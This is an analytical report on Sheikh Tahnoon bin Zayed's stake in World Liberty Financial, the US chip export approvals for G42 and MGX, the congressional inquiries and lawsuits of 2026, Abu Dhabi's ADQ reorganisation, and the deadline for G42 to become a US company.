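| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | 16 January 2025 | 31 January 2026, in the Wall Street Journal |
| MGX invests $2 billion in Binance | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| MGX uses USD1 for the payment | Spring 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
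| A G42 executive advises World Liberty | 2025 | September 2025, in the New York Times |
| Chip framework | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| First chip approval for G42 | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |

Congress thus argued over the chip policy for most of a year without knowing about the stake, though it did know about the USD1 deal. When news of that deal broke, Democrats demanded an ethics investigation and warned of a "quid pro quo that could endanger national security", Axios' *Congress erupts over Trump's billion-dollar crypto deal* (2025) reported. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told his colleagues to withhold support from a bill to regulate stablecoins until they had forced changes to it.

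When Weiss asked him that same month whether G42 had backed World Liberty, Eric Trump answered that he would not "get to who the investors are". House Oversight Democrats' staff report *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), published eleven days before the stake came to light, had already alleged an exchange of crypto money for chips.

### Did the investment buy the chips?

The investment could have bought the policy only if someone with power over chip exports knew about the money and the policy was more generous because of it. The evidence for both conditions is circumstantial.

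The timing is suggestive because a foreign official whose company wanted chips paid the president-elect's family four days before he took office, and the chips followed within the year. The price was high for a company at that stage, and the seller's first share of it went directly to the family. The overlap of people is harder to dismiss as coincidence, since G42 executives sat on the board. The secrecy also fits the allegation, because publicity would have given Congress a reason to hold up the chips. But private companies often don't disclose their investors, and a secret payment can influence only the people who know about it.

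On 2 February 2026, Trump said of the stake, "I don't know about it," and told reporters that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). Wachsman told reporters that any link between the deal and the chip decisions was "100% false", and that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had a role in the sale. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said that Trump stays out of business deals that touch on his constitutional duties and that Witkoff takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

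White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly gave the administration's other, weaker answer in February 2026, when she said that Trump's assets were "in a trust managed by his children" and that there were no conflicts of interest. She had told Axios the same in May 2025, before Aryam's involvement was public. Such a trust keeps Trump from managing the business, but he still profits from it, and his children know who pays. His 2025 financial disclosure listed $57.3 million from World Liberty's token sales. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he didn't take part in the negotiations with G42, Sheikh Tahnoon's company, but received briefings on them as envoy. Witkoff's family stood to receive at least $31 million from Sheikh Tahnoon's vehicle.

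The policy also has explanations that don't involve World Liberty. The UAE had already asked the Biden administration for advanced chips, and it pledged the Trump administration $1.4 trillion in investment. Nvidia wanted the sales and had opposed the diffusion rule, whose repeal lifted the cap for every country in the middle tier. Trump's advisers argued that if American companies didn't supply the Gulf, Huawei eventually would. G42's break with its Chinese partners had also removed one of Washington's objections, at least formally.

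On the day it approved G42's purchase, the Commerce Department allowed Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy the same number of chips. No one has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty, which suggests that a rich Gulf state could get the chips without investing in the company. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump Organization has licensed its name to property projects in Saudi Arabia, but it makes it harder to treat the Aryam money as the deciding factor. The slow and partial delivery of the chips also counts against the idea that the money simply bought access to them.

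Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions that favoured the UAE. They include MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's American business and a $1.4 billion arms sale, approved despite objections that the UAE was arming one side in Sudan's civil war. The list makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because some of the decisions had many other beneficiaries. The lawsuit against Binance, for example, was one of the last in a series of crypto cases that the government was dropping anyway. A list of favourable decisions is also weak evidence without a count of the requests that Washington refused.

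The Democrats' report is more persuasive about the risk the administration accepted. It cites an October 2025 Financial Times article reporting that American intelligence found that technology from G42 had helped China improve its missiles. The Democrats call the technology American, while the newspaper's headline calls it Emirati. Either way, the finding was a reason for caution about G42, and the approval came a month after the article.

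The evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest but not a bribe. Nobody has published a message, a witness account or a contract term that ties the stake to the chips, or shown that Trump knew about Aryam when he approved the framework. The conflict exists even without such proof, because the president's family took a foreign security chief's money while the president's government was deciding whether to trust that man's company with some of the most closely controlled technology in the world. Sheikh Tahnoon didn't need an explicit promise for the investment to make sense, since goodwill in the White House was worth having whatever G42 asked for next.

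### The inquiries in 2026

On 23 June 2026, the five senators, who were the senior Democrats on five committees, wrote to the Republican chairmen asking for hearings at which officials would explain under oath "what they knew and when" about the payments. The senators could not call hearings or issue subpoenas themselves because the majority party controls both. Trump's next financial disclosure named the other owners of World Liberty only as "Third Parties", according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures*.

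In August, World Liberty disclosed in court that its ownership chain included UAE vehicles. News of a second stake emerged the same month. Sheikh Tahnoon and co-investors own 49% of the holding company that World Liberty created for a planned national trust bank, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that charters national banks, had given the bank preliminary approval. If the approval becomes final, an agency of Trump's government will supervise a bank that belongs largely to his family and to the UAE's national security adviser.

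On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Steve Witkoff over the Aryam and MGX deals. He sued on behalf of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin and in which he owns shares. According to FintecDaily, Greenberg argues that the deals hurt Circle's business and broke the Constitution's foreign emoluments clause, which forbids federal officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. He wants the defendants to give up their gains and disclose any other foreign crypto payments to Trump.

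The constitutional case has two difficulties. Trump held no office on 16 January 2025, so Greenberg's argument is easier to make about money that arrived after the inauguration, including any second instalment and the interest on USD1. A court may also ask whether the money came from a state. MGX is close to a state fund, but Aryam may be a private investment by a man who also holds office. The mixing of state and family money in Abu Dhabi, usually a concern for minority shareholders, could therefore decide the case.

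Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. On 18 November House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve his records on World Liberty and other ventures, although their letter doesn't mention the Emirati stake. Elizabeth Warren, who is about to chair the Senate Banking Committee, said "that's what subpoenas were invented for" about witnesses who refuse to come voluntarily, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble as Congress vows* (2026).

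A fall in the WLFI token set off this latest round. The token lost more than 60% of its value within 24 hours in late November and ended up 95% below its peak. Stephen Lynch, a Democratic congressman, said it looked like a "pump-and-dump scheme", in which insiders talk up an asset and then sell. The token's buyers lost about $1.8 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon's side owns shares in the company, which have no claim on the token and no public price. The crash may lower the shares' value indirectly if customers stop trusting World Liberty, but the interest on USD1's reserves doesn't depend on WLFI's price.

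Subpoenas could settle several open questions. World Liberty's records should show who funded Aryam, whether the second $250 million arrived and who received it, and what Xiao and Edelman discussed with the Trumps while G42's application was pending. It will be harder to find out what the president knew, because the White House can claim executive privilege over its internal discussions. An American subpoena cannot reach Sheikh Tahnoon while he stays in Abu Dhabi.

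## The 2026 reorganisation and the condition that G42 become a US company

On 30 January 2026, the day before the Wall Street Journal revealed the World Liberty stake, Sheikh Tahnoon lost ADQ, one of his two large state funds. The Supreme Council put ADQ and its $263 billion of assets under L'imad, a fund a few months old that is chaired by Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled, the president's eldest son. The announcement did not name Sheikh Tahnoon, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026).

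Lists that still name ADQ among his posts, such as Gulf Business's, are therefore out of date. ADQ continues as a subsidiary of L'imad, which held 75.42% of the ports operator AD Ports through it in August, according to MEED's *L'imad eyes full takeover of AD Ports Group* (2026).

### Why ADQ went to the crown prince

Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution* (2026) reported that the council's stated aim was to create "a sovereign investment powerhouse" with diversified assets. The merged group has more than 25 investment companies and platforms and over 250 subsidiaries, according to Zawya. Putting them under one board may well save money and settle who invests in what. That doesn't explain why L'imad, the new fund, absorbed the older and much larger ADQ, when the council could have given L'imad's few assets to ADQ.

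Succession explains the direction better. A senior investment banker told the Financial Times that the time was right for the crown prince to control a sovereign wealth fund of his own (*Abu Dhabi folds assets worth $263bn into new wealth fund*, 2026). The family has a precedent in Mubadala, which Abu Dhabi formed in 2002, when the current president, Sheikh Mohamed, was building up his own power under his father.

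A less friendly reading is that the president wanted to limit his brother's power. Some observers had expected Sheikh Tahnoon to become crown prince in 2023, when the president chose Sheikh Khaled instead, and L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund* concludes that Sheikh Khaled's rise sidelines his uncle. The assets Sheikh Tahnoon lost were important at home and included the country's nuclear power company. EnterpriseAM quoted Diego Lopez of Global SWF, a firm that tracks sovereign funds, calling ADQ's assets "the backbone of the Abu Dhabi economy". Sheikh Tahnoon also no longer oversees the exchange where IHC trades.

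"Sidelines" is still too strong a word. Sheikh Tahnoon kept ADIA, which is about four times the size of ADQ, and L'Orient Today itself saw no sign of tension in the family. Aletihad reported that on 6 October 2026 he chaired Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, with Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled as his vice-chairman, so the crown prince still ranks below him in AI.

The two men also share advisers. Jassem Al Zaabi, L'imad's chief executive, sits on MGX's board and is said to be close to both the president and Sheikh Tahnoon, according to an article that Rupert Bumfrey reposted in February 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak is a director of both MGX and L'imad. The most likely motive seems to be preparing the heir, and the president could hardly do that without taking something from one of the older men.

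### Lunate, Judan and MGX's new fund

Sheikh Tahnoon lost ADQ's assets in the January merger but kept its founding chief executive, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, who is also the UAE's investment minister. The day before the merger, Alsuwaidi left ADQ to run Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager with about $115 billion. Lunate belongs to Chimera Investment, which Sheikh Tahnoon controls, according to The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*.

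Lunate has bought stakes in OpenAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and the hedge fund Brevan Howard. But it invests the $115 billion for clients, and ADQ was one of Lunate's two anchor investors when it launched in 2023. If ADQ has kept its commitment, part of the money Lunate manages now comes from the crown prince's fund.

In February 2026, Sheikh Tahnoon also became chairman of Judan Financial Holding, a new group with $237 billion in banking, insurance and asset management in 13 countries, according to Ithildin's *Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan*. The profile deserves some caution because it still lists ADQ among his posts. It also doesn't show how much of the $237 billion Judan owns, how much it manages for clients and how much is bank loans.

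MGX's $49 billion fund followed in July. It includes money from outside investors, which lets MGX buy more without adding to Abu Dhabi's own holdings. Those investors share the gains and losses, while MGX chooses the investments.

### How much money he directs

Press accounts usually put the assets under Sheikh Tahnoon's control at $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. Both figures are too high now that he no longer controls ADQ, and neither was a clear measure even before that. The $1.4 trillion figure is unrelated to the UAE's pledge to invest the same amount in the United States.

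Gulf Business gave a figure of $1.4 trillion for a list that included ADIA at $1 trillion, MGX at $50 billion, ADQ, G42 and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest bank. With ADQ at $263 billion, ADIA, MGX and ADQ add up to $1.31 trillion. That leaves less than $90 billion for G42 and the bank together.

NDTV put the total for Sheikh Tahnoon's network at about $1.5 trillion in 2024, most of it in the sovereign funds he headed. ADIA at $1 trillion, ADQ at $263 billion and IHC at its market value of almost $240 billion add up to nearly the same amount. That may be a coincidence, since ADQ was growing fast and was probably worth less than $263 billion in 2024. Davidson, in Spear's, gives the sovereign capital alone as "exceeding $1.5 trillion", although he notes in the same sentence that L'imad has absorbed ADQ. Even before the merger, the highest estimate for ADIA plus all of ADQ was only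 $1.46 trillion.

Taking $263 billion out of the two usual totals leaves $1.14 trillion and $1.24 trillion. The subtraction is easy, but what remains still mixes different kinds of money:

- **Assets under management** are what a fund or manager invests, often for somebody else. ADIA invests the emirate's money and Lunate its clients'.
- **Market value** is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. IHC's shares rarely change hands, so its $240 billion is not a sum that anyone could raise by selling them.
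- **A bank's balance sheet** consists largely of loans that it has made with its depositors' money.

Adding these organisations' figures together can count the same money several times. If ADIA put $1 billion into a Lunate fund, the fund bought IHC shares, and the seller deposited the proceeds at First Abu Dhabi Bank, the same $1 billion would appear in ADIA's assets, Lunate's assets, IHC's market value and the bank's balance sheet. Adding the four figures would count it as $4 billion.

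Royal Group and IHC overlap in the same way. Royal Group and PAL Group together hold 61% of IHC, a stake worth about $146 billion at IHC's market value. Adding all of IHC's value to Royal Group's total wealth counts that $146 billion twice.

A more careful estimate counts the IHC stake once and leaves out the bank. The table gives low and high versions in billions of dollars.

| Item | Low | High | Why the figures differ |
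|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | 1,000 | 1,200 | Published estimates of its size vary |
| 61% of IHC | 40 | 146 | Equity in IHC's accounts, or market value |
| MGX's fund | 0 | 49 | Part of it belongs to outside investors |
| Lunate | 0 | 115 | It manages the money for clients |
| **Total** | **1,040** | **1,510** | |

ADIA's upper figure rounds up Global SWF's estimate of nearly $1.2 trillion, as reported by GDN Online, and the $1.18 trillion given in Global Finance's *Abu Dhabi Power Play*. The range assumes that MGX and Lunate hold no money from ADIA or IHC. If they do, the upper total is too high. The range excludes Judan, G42 and Royal Group's unlisted businesses, which have no usable valuation.

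Sheikh Tahnoon therefore directs between $1.0 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The top of the range matches the old headline figure only because Lunate and a larger ADIA have replaced ADQ in the total. ADIA makes up about four-fifths of the high total and almost all of the low one, and the Supreme Council could remove ADIA from his control with one resolution, as it did with ADQ. The IHC stake, the part his family can keep whatever the council decides, is worth between $40 billion and $146 billion.

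The share of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees has fallen. The Financial Times puts that wealth at $1.8 trillion and ADIA at $1.1 trillion. On those figures, the funds he chairs hold about three-fifths of the total, down from about three-quarters before the merger.

### What the July 2026 export rule allows

American export policy also moved in his favour that year. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its controls on the UAE, publishing the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Its reasons included the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury (the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February) and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Combs (2026), in *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership*, also presents the change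 as recognition of a defence partner.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that determine which controlled goods they can receive without an export licence. It removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict trade related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. It then added the UAE to A:5, a favoured group that includes India, South Korea and European states.

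The move alone would have let almost every company in the UAE obtain the most advanced chips without a licence. Since May 2025 the department has enforced its licence requirement for these chips only on exports to certain D groups, including D:4, and to companies with headquarters or parents in places such as China. The department therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a short list of recipients.

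| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | Military, space and other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Exemption available | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No exemption | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Exemption available | None |
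| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No exemption | None given |

The approval for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned corporations or contractors, so G42 cannot use it by working for a ministry. A place on the list also doesn't override the separate controls on dangerous uses and users. But the rule sets no annual limit on the number of chips, so G42, which needed specific approval for its first 35,000 under the 2025 framework, can now order as many as Nvidia will sell it.

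MGX's treatment is based on a single sentence in the introduction, outside the amended regulations, which says the department "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The department doesn't say why it named MGX, what would be grounds for refusal, or whether the promise has a time limit.

### The deadline of 6 April 2027

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts nine months. According to the rule's introduction, they will have to apply for new authorisation if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding note attached to their entries is stricter. Even if they have become American, their approval expires automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise.

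The rule also does not define a US company. The term could mean a company registered in Delaware, one headquartered in the United States, one with mostly American shareholders or one actually run by Americans. G42 could meet the first test in a few days by filing paperwork, but meeting the last would end Sheikh Tahnoon's control. The department could have been clearer, since it describes the eight exempt American companies as "U.S.-headquartered" and tests companies linked to China by where their ultimate parent is based.

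G42 began looking at its options almost at once, and by 15 July it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In early September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

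A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was a new vehicle in the United States, and the executives had made no final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it doesn't comment on confidential discussions.

No sale had emerged by early December, four months before the deadline. G42 has continued to do business with American companies. On 2 November, it and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed a deal with OpenAI to bring advanced AI into ADNOC's operations, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026).

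Missing the deadline would hurt G42 but probably wouldn't stop the Abu Dhabi campus. The exemption depends on who ultimately receives and uses the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle, which are to run Stargate UAE, have their own approvals, which don't expire. G42 would lose licence-free access to chips for its own cloud business, including Core42's. It might also find it harder to borrow for new data centres, since lenders want assurance that the buildings will have chips.

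### The argument over MGX and Chinese customers

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the sentence about MGX and called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In that sentence, the Trump administration promised, without publishing a reason, to look favourably on applications from MGX, which had paid Binance in the Trump family's stablecoin. The promise gives MGX less than G42 got from its exemption, because MGX must still apply and officials can refuse. But an unexplained favour to a business partner of the president's family is hard to defend, and the department could have avoided the problem by leaving the sentence out.

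The other objection is that Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they are not allowed to buy. Export controls apply to the hardware, but a customer in Beijing can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes this as the critics' main fear. The rule requires every "end user" of the chips to have approval, but the department relied on an existing definition of the term and didn't specify whether it covers someone who only rents computing time.

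The Commerce Department's defence is that the UAE leads its region in controlling sensitive trade. The department also keeps an export control officer in the country and works with the local authorities against smuggling. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that someone will ship the chips on to China, since an officer can go and count servers, but a poor answer to the fear about renting, because the officer can't tell who is using a server by looking at it.

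In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its data centres. American officials would use it to check that nobody was gaining access in breach of US export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. The system's value will depend on how well it identifies customers, since a Chinese company can rent computing capacity through a subsidiary registered in another country.

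Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). That view has merit, because a customer that depends on American chips has a reason to accept American monitoring that it would not have if it bought from Huawei. But unlimited purchases let G42 stockpile chips before April, which would weaken that reason.

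### What American owners could change

TNW argues that American ownership would turn G42's licence into "a property right", because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing. That overstates how secure G42 would be. The eight American companies' listings have no expiry date, but the Commerce Department can amend their list too.

A genuine sale would still matter, because an American majority owner could appoint most of the board, choose the chief executive and demand to see who the customers are. Microsoft's minority stake and single board seat give it much less power. American prosecutors and courts could also reach the parent company and its executives much more easily than they can reach an Emirati company now. For example, if Commerce found that G42 had served a banned Chinese customer, it could penalise an owner with assets and other business in the United States.

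The data centres would stay where they are. Abu Dhabi would still supply the land and electricity, and its police could still enter the buildings. In a serious dispute between the two governments, the UAE would have physical control of the machines even though their legal owner was American. American ownership wouldn't protect the site from attack either, and Iran has already threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate project there.

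The choice of chairman would show how much control had moved. If Sheikh Tahnoon kept the post, he would still see G42's plans and could speak to its managers as the UAE's national security adviser. Few employees who live in Abu Dhabi would find it easy to refuse him, whoever owned 51% of the company. Putting G42 under a new American parent company run by the same people would change even less. It might meet the wording of the "U.S. company" condition without giving any American the power to overrule the chairman.

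The buyer's independence matters for the same reason. Silver Lake, for example, is American but is also MGX's partner in the chipmaker Altera. A buyer that hopes MGX will invest in its next deal would have a reason to go easy on MGX's chairman. The rule does not require an American chairman, regular audits of the customer list or a buyer without large Emirati investors, but the Commerce Department could address the problem by adding those conditions.

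G42 may avoid having to sell if it applies for new authorisation. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. All three officials report to the president, whose family co-owns a cryptocurrency company with G42's chairman.
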